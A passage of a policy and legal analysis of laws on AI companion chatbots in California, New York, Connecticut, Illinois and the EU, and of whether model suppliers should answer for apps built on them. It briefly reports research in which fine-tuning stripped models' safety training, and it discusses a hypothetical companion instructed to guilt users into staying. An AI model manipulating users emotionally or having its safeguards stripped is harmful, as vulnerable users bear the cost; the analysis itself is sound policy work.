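Informal therapy falls under a different kind of law, which borrows from professional licensing. Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to the bill's official synopsis, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* explains that professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but not for the therapeutic interaction itself. The act took effect in August 2025. The law firm HeplerBroom advises that the act covers providers anywhere who serve Illinois residents, and that companies offering AI for self-help should not claim to provide therapy.

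The advice also shows how an app maker can stay outside the law. The ten-person firm would clearly be in trouble if it advertised an "AI therapist", but it would probably be outside the act if it sold "a girlfriend who really listens", even if a user told it about his depression every evening. Many people already use companion apps for emotional support, and most of them can provide it without using the word "therapy".

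### The European Union's bans and disclosure rules

The EU's AI Act also has deployment-based rules, and some apply directly to the ten-person firm because it is the provider of an AI system.

The act bans selling or using a system that materially distorts people's behavior through manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behavior in the same harmful way by exploiting a person's vulnerability, but only if the vulnerability comes from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The second ban covers a 13-year-old but doesn't obviously cover a lonely adult.

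These bans could cover a companion app that coaxes a child into self-harm, but they are a poor fit for an ordinary "I miss you" email sent to bring back a paying adult. A regulator would have to show that the email impaired the user's ability to decide and that significant harm was likely, and paying for another month's subscription is hardly a significant harm.

According to the European Commission, a newer and more specific ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" apps, which make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Some companion apps let users model a companion on a real person's picture, and some can generate explicit images. An app that does both with the same picture may violate the ban, even if its main business is chat.

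The disclosure duty prevents deception but does little about dependence. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. That exception probably covers a product sold as an "AI girlfriend". Knowing may not change much anyway, since research quoted in the California committee's analysis finds that users are often fully aware that companions aren't real people and still experience the relationship as meaningful.

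### Is a companion app high-risk?

The AI Act's most demanding duties are for "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and test for accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs outside assessment under other EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose on a list that includes hiring, education, credit, policing and migration.

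Companionship isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses, so an ordinary romantic companion is very probably not high-risk. A companion that infers emotions from a user's voice or face might be, because emotion recognition is listed. But the act defines emotion recognition by biometric data, so a system that infers the same emotions from typed words doesn't count. An app that its maker sells as a treatment for depression could be high-risk as a medical device, and a talking toy could be high-risk if toy-safety law requires an outside assessment.

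An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2, 2027, and those for products to August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Oddly, a program that sorts job applications will face detailed duties, while one that a teenager confides in for three hours a night will mostly just have to disclose that it is a program.

### What the ten-person firm owes

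The table assumes that the firm has users in all these places, relies on a tickbox to keep minors out, doesn't offer therapy, and in version B runs the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

| Rule | Version A: paid access to a large model | Version B: fine-tuned open model |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier rules** | | |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Connecticut SB 5 (whistleblower section) | Nothing | Nothing, though arguable if the firm fine-tunes a model trained above the threshold |
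| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House accord | Nothing, as it did not sign | Nothing, as it did not sign |
| **Deployment-based rules** | | |
| California SB 243 | AI notice if users could be misled, published self-harm protocol, warning about minors, yearly report from July 2027 | Same |
| California SB 1119 | Determine ages and publish how; many further duties if it admits children | Same |
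| New York's 2025 companion law | Crisis referrals, AI reminders | Same |
| New York S9051B | A real age check, or removal of the twelve features | Same |
| Connecticut SB 5 (companion sections) | Self-harm protocol, no claims to be human, AI notices if users could be misled, safeguards for likely minors | Same |
| Illinois therapy act | Nothing, if it neither offers nor advertises therapy | Same |
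| EU bans | No harmful manipulation, no sexual images of real people without consent | Same |
| EU chatbot disclosure | Tell users it is an AI, unless obvious | Same |
| EU high-risk duties | Very probably nothing | Same |
| EU duties for very large services | Nothing | Nothing |

The firm's duties don't change when it switches from a rented model to its own copy, because none of the deployment-based rules depends on who trained the model or how. The tickbox doesn't satisfy the New York law in either version. The firm also has a smaller duty in Connecticut, unrelated to companionship. Since October 2026, anyone selling an AI subscription there has had to disclose in writing the limits they may place on the service, and get the customer's acceptance, before taking payment.

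### Who slips through, and who gets caught

The last row of the table reflects the size of the service. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and pay for independent audits. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as such a service in August 2026. OpenCharacter, with 100,000 users, would need 450 times as many to reach that number, even if all of them lived in the EU. The act also requires ordinary online platforms to protect minors, but exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

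California has made a similar choice on audits. Under SB 1119, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no child-safety audit until 2032, although their other duties start in 2027. The exemption addresses a complaint by a group called American Innovators Network that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. But for about five years, nobody outside a small firm will routinely check whether the firm follows its published policy.

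Sexual image tools are another gap. A website that turns a typed description into an explicit picture doesn't sustain a relationship, so it isn't a companion under California's or Connecticut's definition. New York's wider definition might cover the website if it keeps responding to a user's changes. When a person downloads an open-weight model and writes his own persona for it, there is no operator.

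The definitions are also broad enough to cover products not usually called companions. According to the California committee's analysis, ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, remember past chats and can be highly sycophantic. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, however, warns that companies with general-purpose chatbots may struggle to tell whether SB 243 covers them. New York's text is clearer, and Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reads it as covering general assistants and any brand that offers a licensed model through its own chat window.

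Supporters of product-based rules mostly welcome this breadth. Teenagers confide in ChatGPT too, and the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, are suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT told him. A law limited to apps sold as romantic companions would not have covered the chatbot he used. The drawback is that a homework helper has to follow rules that legislators wrote with romantic companions in mind.

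### Too vague?

Critics have plenty of examples of problems with New York's law, and Brinsa relays several from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a child confides something and the chatbot replies "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the reply might count as encouragement or as forbidden flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks on Tuesday about a candy bar with peanuts in it, the twelve-hour rule may stop the chatbot from taking the allergy into account.

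The words "at any point" add to the problem because they could make one stray sentence a violation, and language models are somewhat unpredictable. Suppose that a careful firm's homework helper sends children 100,000 replies a month and flatters a child in one out of every 10,000. The act has no rule for counting violations, but if a court counts each reply separately, the firm commits about ten a month, with a maximum penalty of $250,000.

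These faults are serious, but they come mostly from New York's drafting. California's SB 1119 deals with much the same behavior but requires "reasonable measures" to prevent it, so one bad reply from a well-tested chatbot isn't automatically a violation. It bars praise only when it is "disproportionate to the context". Its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, which resolves the peanut example. Some of New York's categories are also clear enough, such as explicit sexual material and encouragement to keep secrets from adults. The attorney general can clarify others by regulation, and her office should know what the drafters meant, since Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that she helped write the bill.

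### Too easy to avoid?

Relabeling its AI girlfriend would do little to help the ten-person firm avoid these rules. The app wouldn't qualify for New York's exemption for productivity tools because it can talk about other things, or for California's exemption for game characters because it can talk about sex. Moving abroad wouldn't free the firm from New York's act, which applies whenever the user is in the state. If the owners split the business into several companies to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery, a New York court must hold the affiliates jointly liable.

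The Illinois law is much easier to avoid, because it depends so heavily on what the seller claims to offer. A firm could also easily avoid SB 243's duties toward minors by choosing not to find out who its users were. In both cases, the firm controls what triggers the duties. New York's definition and age check leave firms less control, which is also why they cover so many other products.

It is unclear whether anyone would enforce the rules against Rudolf Fancsiki's two-person company in Romania. A California user can at least sue without waiting for a prosecutor. In Connecticut and New York, enforcement depends on a single office in each state, which would have to make a small foreign app a priority while also pursuing much larger companies.

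### Too hard on adults and lawful speech?

None of these state laws stops an adult from having a romantic, explicit AI companion that remembers everything they say. For adults, the companion laws mainly require notices and crisis referrals. Even so, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined industry in opposing SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*.

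Age checks are the larger burden. Under S9051B, adult New Yorkers must establish their age before a chatbot may flatter them, and for a sexual companion this could mean linking their identity to very private conversations. The act tries to limit this danger by requiring the operator to delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow legal exceptions, and to use it for nothing else. But this depends on small firms keeping their promises about data, and Seewa AI's users also believed that nobody else could read their chats.

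Minors also lose access to lawful speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council's warning that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the bill could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding assistants and that its vague language raises First Amendment concerns.

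The constitutional objection is much stronger against some of the twelve categories than against others. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. It reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, and that the burden on adults was incidental. A New York age check for explicit chat has a similar justification. On the same reasoning, it seems harder to justify requiring a 40-year-old to prove his age before a chatbot can tell him which film it prefers, or forbidding the chatbot to tell a 17-year-old at all.

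## The case for making model suppliers answer for what is built on them

The state companion laws put almost all their duties on app makers, and Connecticut's expressly excludes a model supplier whose customers decide what to do with the model. When the ten-person firm rents a large model for its girlfriend app, the supplier earns money from every message, but the firm has to write the self-harm protocol, check ages and pay any fines. Some people think the supplier should answer for the app too.

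Rules could make suppliers answer for apps built on their models in several ways. The weakest rule would only require suppliers to tell app makers what the model does badly. A stronger one would require them to check who their customers are and cut off those who misuse the model. The strongest would make them pay when an app harms someone.

### Few suppliers, thousands of app makers

Suppliers are much easier to find than app makers. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for renting and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of other models. A regulator could inspect a handful of suppliers, but not all of these organizations and models. If one supplier trains its model to respond better when a user mentions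 suicide, thousands of apps may improve at once, including those from firms that don't know the law.

Suppliers also have the money and expertise to test their models. A ten-person firm can't do much about a model that learned during its original training to flatter people.

A supplier that charges by usage also earns more when people use an app heavily, though the app maker may not. The ten-person firm gets $12 a month from a subscriber however long they chat, but in version A, where it rents the model, it pays the supplier for every message. The top 1% of OpenCharacter's users chat for three or four hours a day. At the same pace of messages, the supplier would earn six to eight times as much from a user like that as from someone who chats for the average half hour. The most dependent users therefore bring the supplier the most revenue, while the app maker may lose money on them.

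*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the most developed academic account of these relationships. It describes a lopsided dependence, in which a supplier barely needs any one customer but the customer may be unable to run its product without the supplier. Faults in a supplier's model, such as bias, pass to every app built on it. An app maker may notice a fault only when its product does something odd, and may then struggle to find the source. Large suppliers can also use customers' data to improve their models, so customers contribute to the supplier's research.

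### No one company controls the whole chain

Philosophers and political scientists call this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The usual answer for software was to put responsibility on the organization that made it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this no longer works well when separate companies each run a part of the product and may know little about companies one or two steps away. The paper's reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, goes further and says there is often no single entity that anyone could legitimately hold accountable.

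That conclusion seems too strong for companion apps. The ten-person firm chose the persona, the memory and the tickbox, so it is plainly responsible for those. But the paper supports holding suppliers responsible alongside app makers. It cites EU data-protection law, where the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that several companies can be responsible for the same chain of processing. Their responsibility may be joint if they have common interests in the processing, and separate if their interests diverge.

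The paper does not propose a concrete way to divide responsibility, and the right division may vary from one chain to another. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says policymakers need to understand how different chains work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of market for health-care AI and argues that a party's position and power in the chain may shape how others respond when it is harmed. A companion app's user has a weak position and very little power, since he has no contract with the model supplier and may not know its name.

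### Regulate the modifier, the supplier or neither

Williams and colleagues consider the choice from a policymaker's perspective. They deliberately define a downstream developer broadly, as anyone who modifies someone else's model. Modification includes fine-tuning, prompting, and additions such as search tools and "scaffolding", software that organizes the model's reasoning or passes information between several copies of it.

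They worry that such changes can defeat the supplier's precautions. Researchers have cheaply undone a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. One team covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service until it would act on harmful instructions. Another found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The ten-person firm might fine-tune a model on romantic dialogue and never notice that the model has become worse at handling talk of suicide.

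One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification instead of relying on the supplier to do so. But the rules would apply to a huge and varied group. Small firms would bear disproportionate costs, and some might leave the market or break the rules and hope not to be caught. Others might be willing to comply but lack enough access to the underlying model to find or fix its faults.

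A second option is to regulate suppliers and require them to reduce the risks from what others do with their models. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty. For a supplier whose customers make companion apps, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | What the supplier might have to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Find out how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it on erotic dialogue |
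| Monitoring | Watch for customers who weaken its safeguards, then report them or cut them off |
| Limits on modification | Block fine-tuning above a set amount of computation, or make extra checks first |
| Customer checks | Establish who a customer is before granting access |
| Safety margins | Make the model safer than it needs to be unmodified, to allow for what customers do |
| License terms | State which modifications it forbids, and enforce the ban |
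| Information | Tell app makers about known weaknesses, such as poor replies late in a long conversation |

This option keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on practices many suppliers already say they follow, but it has serious drawbacks. The regulator might have no power over an app maker that gets past the supplier's controls. A supplier could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent from doing. Suppliers might also ban modifications outright, or store customers' chats for long periods to prove they were monitoring them. Many of the duties would be impractical for open-weight models.

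The last option is to pass no new regulation. Governments could instead clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, applies to downstream developers, or publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can cover dangers that rule-makers didn't foresee, and it applies only to harm that has happened. But courts develop it slowly, and carelessness is hard to prove because an injured user knows far less than the companies do about how the model works. Contracts can also shift the cost between companies, because a supplier's terms may require the app maker to cover any claim. Developers with few resources can ignore voluntary guidance.

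Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance at the very least. Any regulations on suppliers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. The researchers also recommend that governments monitor harms from modified models and be ready to regulate some downstream developers directly.

In their sketch of that last step, a developer that modifies a model can come under the rules only if the original model is already regulated. The developer is then covered if it knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or had other reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the supplier. It would have to register and show either that its changes add no unacceptable risk or that it has dealt with the risk. If the regime covers only frontier models, the ten-person firm with its fine-tuned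 8-billion-parameter model is exempt because the original model isn't regulated.

The paper also leaves out firms that use a model unmodified, as many wrappers do. Persona instructions can count as a modification, but Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with changes that make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards. A girlfriend persona may do neither, so the model can work as its supplier intended while the app sends "I miss you" emails to a 13-year-old.

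So their recommendation supports supplier duties for companion apps mostly by analogy. They also found surprisingly few verified examples of concrete harm by downstream developers, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of suppliers

The AI Act already gives suppliers some duties toward the firms that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the basic duty of a general-purpose model's supplier is to give firms that intend to build the model into their systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The supplier must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including its test results.

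This is a duty to inform, and it doesn't make the supplier responsible for what the app maker does with the information. It also has a large exemption. A supplier that releases a model under a free and open-source license, and publishes its weights and details of its architecture and use, doesn't have to provide either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The ten-person firm has a right to the supplier's documentation in version A, where it rents its model. In version B, where it downloads and fine-tunes a small open model, it may have no such right, although it needs the information more because it is changing the model.

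The act itself doesn't specify who must comply after someone fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute comes from the Commission's guidelines.

Article 25 deals with how responsibility passes along the chain, but only for high-risk systems, and it mostly passes downward. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

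- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of the third. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company does not change the system itself, but recruitment is on the act's high-risk list, so the company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

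The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the act was amended in July 2026, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

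Another paragraph of Article 25 requires companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider will get. Open-source suppliers are generally exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. Schnurr points out that it is unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses can still be required to help the provider under this paragraph.

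An ordinary romantic companion app is very probably not high-risk, so none of this applies to it. If the ten-person firm started selling its app as a treatment for depression and the app became high-risk as a medical device, the firm would have the provider's duties and the model supplier would have to agree to help.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would put somewhat more responsibility on companies that sell general-purpose systems. A system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk if the provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion buried in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. DLA Piper (2026), by contrast, says the user of such a system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on a provider's duties.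 The guidelines are neither final nor binding, but they and the exemption in Article 25 each give companies a good reason to write down what customers may not do.

### Usage policies and customer checks

Most commercial suppliers already have a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with a model. For a small app maker, the policy works much like a private regulation, since breaking it can mean losing access to the model. A supplier could forbid sexual role-play with minors in every country where it has customers, without waiting for a legislature to act.

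But a usage policy is part of a contract, and the supplier can overlook a violation by a customer who pays well. The parents of a child harmed by an app aren't parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. A law could close this gap by requiring suppliers to state what uses they prohibit and enforce those prohibitions. Williams and colleagues compare this requirement with the EU's existing rules on social media platforms' terms of service.

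Enforcement is easier if the supplier knows who its customers are. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that companies renting out AI models typically made few or no checks on customers' identities or intentions. Small customers accepted a standard contract and paid for each request. Proposed "know your customer" checks, a term from banking, might require a supplier to ask the ten-person firm its legal name, what its app does, whether children can use it and how the firm would know. The supplier could compare the answers with the app's public listing in a few minutes.

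Other industries already make suppliers of more dangerous goods take some responsibility for how those goods are used. Under EU law, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. American makers of food additives must put directions for safe use on the label. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied them and whom they supplied, so that regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient. Similar records for AI would let an investigator find out which model a companion app was using when a user died, and which other apps used the same model.

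However, checks by individual suppliers are easy to get around, because a firm banned by one supplier can open an account with another the same day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that refusing access to developers with a record of violations would require some sort of central register.

### Is a girlfriend app foreseeable?

Suppliers can reply that they cannot know everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Williams and colleagues agree that suppliers are unlikely to predict every risky modification. Schnurr adds that a company with many customers may find it difficult, if not impossible, to monitor all their uses, and that even a company with few customers may see little of what they do. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes his paper, but the views are his own.

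This is a good argument against making suppliers responsible for every use, but romantic companionship is a well-known one. Companies that restrict explicit content in their terms have evidently thought of it. The law could limit a supplier's duty to well-known uses and to problems that someone has reported to it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, want accountability to put more weight on monitoring outcomes, which requires less foresight. If five app makers report that a model encourages self-harm late in long conversations, the supplier no longer has to predict the problem. It is harder to say how much the supplier can see and stop in practice, especially once the weights are on someone else's machine.

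### The safest customer is no customer

A supplier that has to answer for its customers can protect itself most cheaply by refusing the risky ones. Suppose the ten-person firm has 10,000 subscribers and spends a tenth of its revenue on the rented model. The supplier receives $144,000 a year, perhaps half of it ($72,000) profit. If the supplier had to pay $5 million whenever the app contributed to a suicide, it would lose money on the account on average once the yearly chance of such a claim passed 1.44%, or about one in 70. It would probably close the account at a risk well below that, since a lawsuit also brings legal fees and bad publicity.

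The same calculation applies to a charity that runs a grief-support chatbot, or a company that teaches teenagers about sex. Their users may be more vulnerable than the girlfriend app's, and the supplier earns just as little from them. Adults who want a lawful erotic companion would lose access to one too. There is precedent for this, since some suppliers already restrict explicit content for adults when no law requires it.

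Supporters of supplier responsibility can answer by narrowing the duty. A supplier would be liable for harm only if it had skipped required steps, such as checking its customer or acting on a credible complaint. It would then have much less reason to drop a customer that passed the checks. But some injured users would get nothing from the supplier, the richest company in the chain.

### Private licensors

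Customer checks would also strengthen companies that are already powerful, because a few suppliers would in effect decide which small firms could sell companion apps. A government licensing office normally has to give reasons and allow appeals, but a supplier can change its terms or withdraw a service. Suppliers may also compete with the firms they judge, since ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companion chatbots under California law. That commercial interest could bias even a supplier's honest judgment that a rival's app is dangerous.

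Suppliers can already close an app maker's account, so a law could set conditions on that power. It could require suppliers to publish their criteria, give reasons when they close an account and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. A ten-person firm would then be better protected than it is now, although it would still have to survive while it waited for a decision.

The privacy problem is harder to fix. If suppliers must prove that they watch for abuse, they have a reason to keep their own copies of very intimate conversations, which could also leak. Checking the customer's identity and product avoids most of this danger because it doesn't require anyone to read the chats.

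Strict rules for rented models would also encourage app makers to download models instead. Many already move toward downloaded models as they grow, and most of the duties in the table are hard to apply after a download. A supplier of open weights can still test the model before release and describe its weaknesses in a public document. EU law exempts many such suppliers from providing that documentation. Ending the exemption would give the firm in version B at least the information it would have had as a paying customer.

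## The case for enforcing existing law and sparing small firms new duties

A regulator can act against Seewa AI's false promise of private chats without an AI law, because misleading customers is already illegal in the United States and the European Union for firms of any size. Some people think most complaints about companion apps are of this sort. They want governments to hire investigators and enforce existing laws, and to spare small firms new duties.

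### No exemption for AI

American officials of both parties agree that existing law covers AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, said in 2024 that the laws on the books had no exemption for AI. Her successors have dropped some of her cases but kept that principle. In December 2025 they cancelled a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service, because they thought the company had broken no law. But the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* added that the agency would keep pursuing anyone who used AI to break the law. Her successors also oppose new rules. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) told senators that the agency targets "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception" instead of "burdening innovation by regulation".

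General laws are also hard to escape by changing the product. If sexual image websites collect personal data and sell subscriptions, privacy and consumer law apply to them, even though California's companion laws do not cover them.

Product-liability law may help too. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a "product" whose maker must pay for a defective design, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a bereaved mother's product-liability claims against Character.AI go ahead. The EU's revised product-liability directive expressly covers software and counts medically recognized psychological harm as an injury. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

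### Andreessen Horowitz and the revenue threshold

The other half of the argument is that new duties would help large companies by burdening their small competitors. Its most prominent supporter is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner, describes companies of seven people, most with PhDs in computer science and none with a background in law. He says that writing an impact report would slow them down badly and that some may have to consider staying out of regulated markets, while Google and Meta can hire "an army of lawyers".

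Legislators who offer to exempt startups often propose a threshold based on computing power or training cost. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that neither measure separates small firms from large ones, because companies now build on each other's models. They give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's. The final training run probably cost under $1,000, but the two companies' research and development behind it may have cost close to $1 billion. A startup that builds on such a model can't know which figure counts toward the threshold.

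They prefer a threshold based on revenue, which a company earns only once people are using its product and which it can use to pay for lawyers. They think the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal was too low, and speak more favorably of the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal.

The hypothetical ten-person firm, with 10,000 subscribers at $12 a month, takes in $1.44 million a year. Even the Colorado threshold would exempt it. If legislators put such a threshold in a companion-chatbot law, the firm would have no obligations under that law, even if its app harmed a child.

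Andreessen Horowitz makes a slightly different request. It wants legislators to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, and argues that this approach "holds all companies, regardless of size, accountable". Supporters of companion laws could agree with that, but they disagree with the firm about whether regulating use includes duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as age checks, or only penalties for harmful conduct. The examples in the two pieces don't settle this, because they mostly concern startups that train or fine-tune models and fear audits and impact reports, and a firm that rents a model and adds a girlfriend persona faces a different problem.

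Appenzeller says openly that he invests in these small startups, and Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023. The burden on a seven-person company may still be real, but Andreessen Horowitz has a financial stake in how legislators weigh it.

### The GDPR

The GDPR gives regulators in the EU their most powerful existing tool. A firm needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. There are six, including the user's consent and the need to carry out a contract with the user. The ten-person firm can probably rely on the contract to store a subscriber's chats, since he is paying for a companion that remembers him. It would struggle to rely on the contract to train a new model on those chats.

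The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which include information about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and politics. A firm may not process such data unless an exception applies, and for a companion app the obvious exception is explicit consent to a specific use. Accepting the terms of service isn't enough. A romantic companion app collects this kind of information almost every time someone uses it.

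Data protection by design requires a firm to build safeguards into the product from the start, taking account of their cost and the risks to users. By default, the product may process only the data it needs for each purpose. A firm might encrypt chats so that its own staff can't browse them, or delete users' photos once it no longer needs them.

A regulator can temporarily ban a firm from processing data before it finishes a full investigation. Such a ban effectively shuts down a companion app, because the app can't answer a message without processing it. Italy's regulator imposed such a ban on the companion app Replika in 2023.

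Fines can reach €20 million, or 4% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. For the ten-person firm, the maximum is well over ten times what it earns in a year, though any fine must be proportionate. The maximums are half as large for breaches of the design duty alone.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main American consumer-protection statute, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Each word has its own test.

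The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. The agency must show that a company made a false claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choices. It need not prove that the company deceived anyone, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains in comments to the agency. A false promise that chats are private easily meets this test. An advertisement for an "AI therapist" might also meet it, since the FTC has acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer".

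Unfairness doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive. In the Rytr order, the FTC lists three situations in which this theory has worked: the company supplied deceptive marketing material, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that its customer would break the law. Only the third is likely to apply to the supplier of a general-purpose model, because such a model has many honest uses. The supplier might be liable if it had received repeated complaints about a customer's false privacy promises, but would not be if it had heard nothing. A supplier that had heard nothing would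 be like a maker of pencils or typewriters, a comparison that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made in his original dissent.

The remedies are weaker than Europe's. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. For 40 years it relied mainly on another provision of the act to recover money for defrauded consumers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the provision doesn't allow this. The FTC has asked Congress to restore the power. It now often depends on companies agreeing to pay in a settlement.

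### Children's data and the models trained on it

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and any other service that actually knows it is collecting a child's data. A talking toy for six-year-olds is clearly covered. The ten-person firm says its app is for adults, so it has no duties under COPPA until it learns that a particular user is under 13. COPPA doesn't protect users who are 13 or older.

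The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. If a company trained a model on data it gathered unlawfully, deleting only the data would let it keep most of the benefit. A 2022 COPPA settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy models built with data from its weight-loss app for children. The FTC doesn't always order this. As it describes its 2025 settlement with the robot-toy maker Apitor, the company must delete the children's data unless it notifies their parents and gets consent. In Europe, the board of national data-protection regulators thinks its members can order a model's deletion where this is proportionate.

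This penalty is frightening for a company that spent millions of dollars training its own model, but much less so for a wrapper. If the ten-person firm had to delete its fine-tuned model, it could download the original again and retrain it on lawful dialogue for a few thousand dollars. Deleting the saved notes would hurt the firm more, because every companion would immediately lose what it had stored about its user.

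### A lawful app that won't let you say goodnight

Suppose the ten-person firm hires a privacy lawyer. It gets explicit consent for each use of intimate data, encrypts the chats, checks ages properly and states on every screen that the companion is software. But it also instructs the model to make users feel guilty about leaving. When a man types that he is going to bed, the companion replies that she will cry until he comes back, so he stays another hour. This happens most nights for a year, and he stops seeing his friends.

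It is hard to say which of these laws the firm has broken. The firm has a lawful basis for using his data. A reasonable customer who has read the notices knows that no one will actually cry. COPPA does not apply because he is an adult. None of the three laws directly requires the firm to show that its companion's emotional design is safe.

Most of the new companion laws would do little for this man either, which is a point in favor of relying on existing law. The new laws, especially California's SB 1119, would do much more for a 15-year-old.

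Unfairness is the most promising way to cover the goodnight messages, but the FTC would have to show injury. It wrote in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so its lawyers would look for lost money or damaged health. A second obstacle is that the man could have closed the app or cancelled his subscription, though a child or someone in a crisis might find that much harder. Finally, the agency would have to weigh the harm against the benefits. Guilt-tripping goodbyes have few, but a companion's warmth and memory comfort many users. The test therefore works better against particular tricks than against an app that users grow too attached to.

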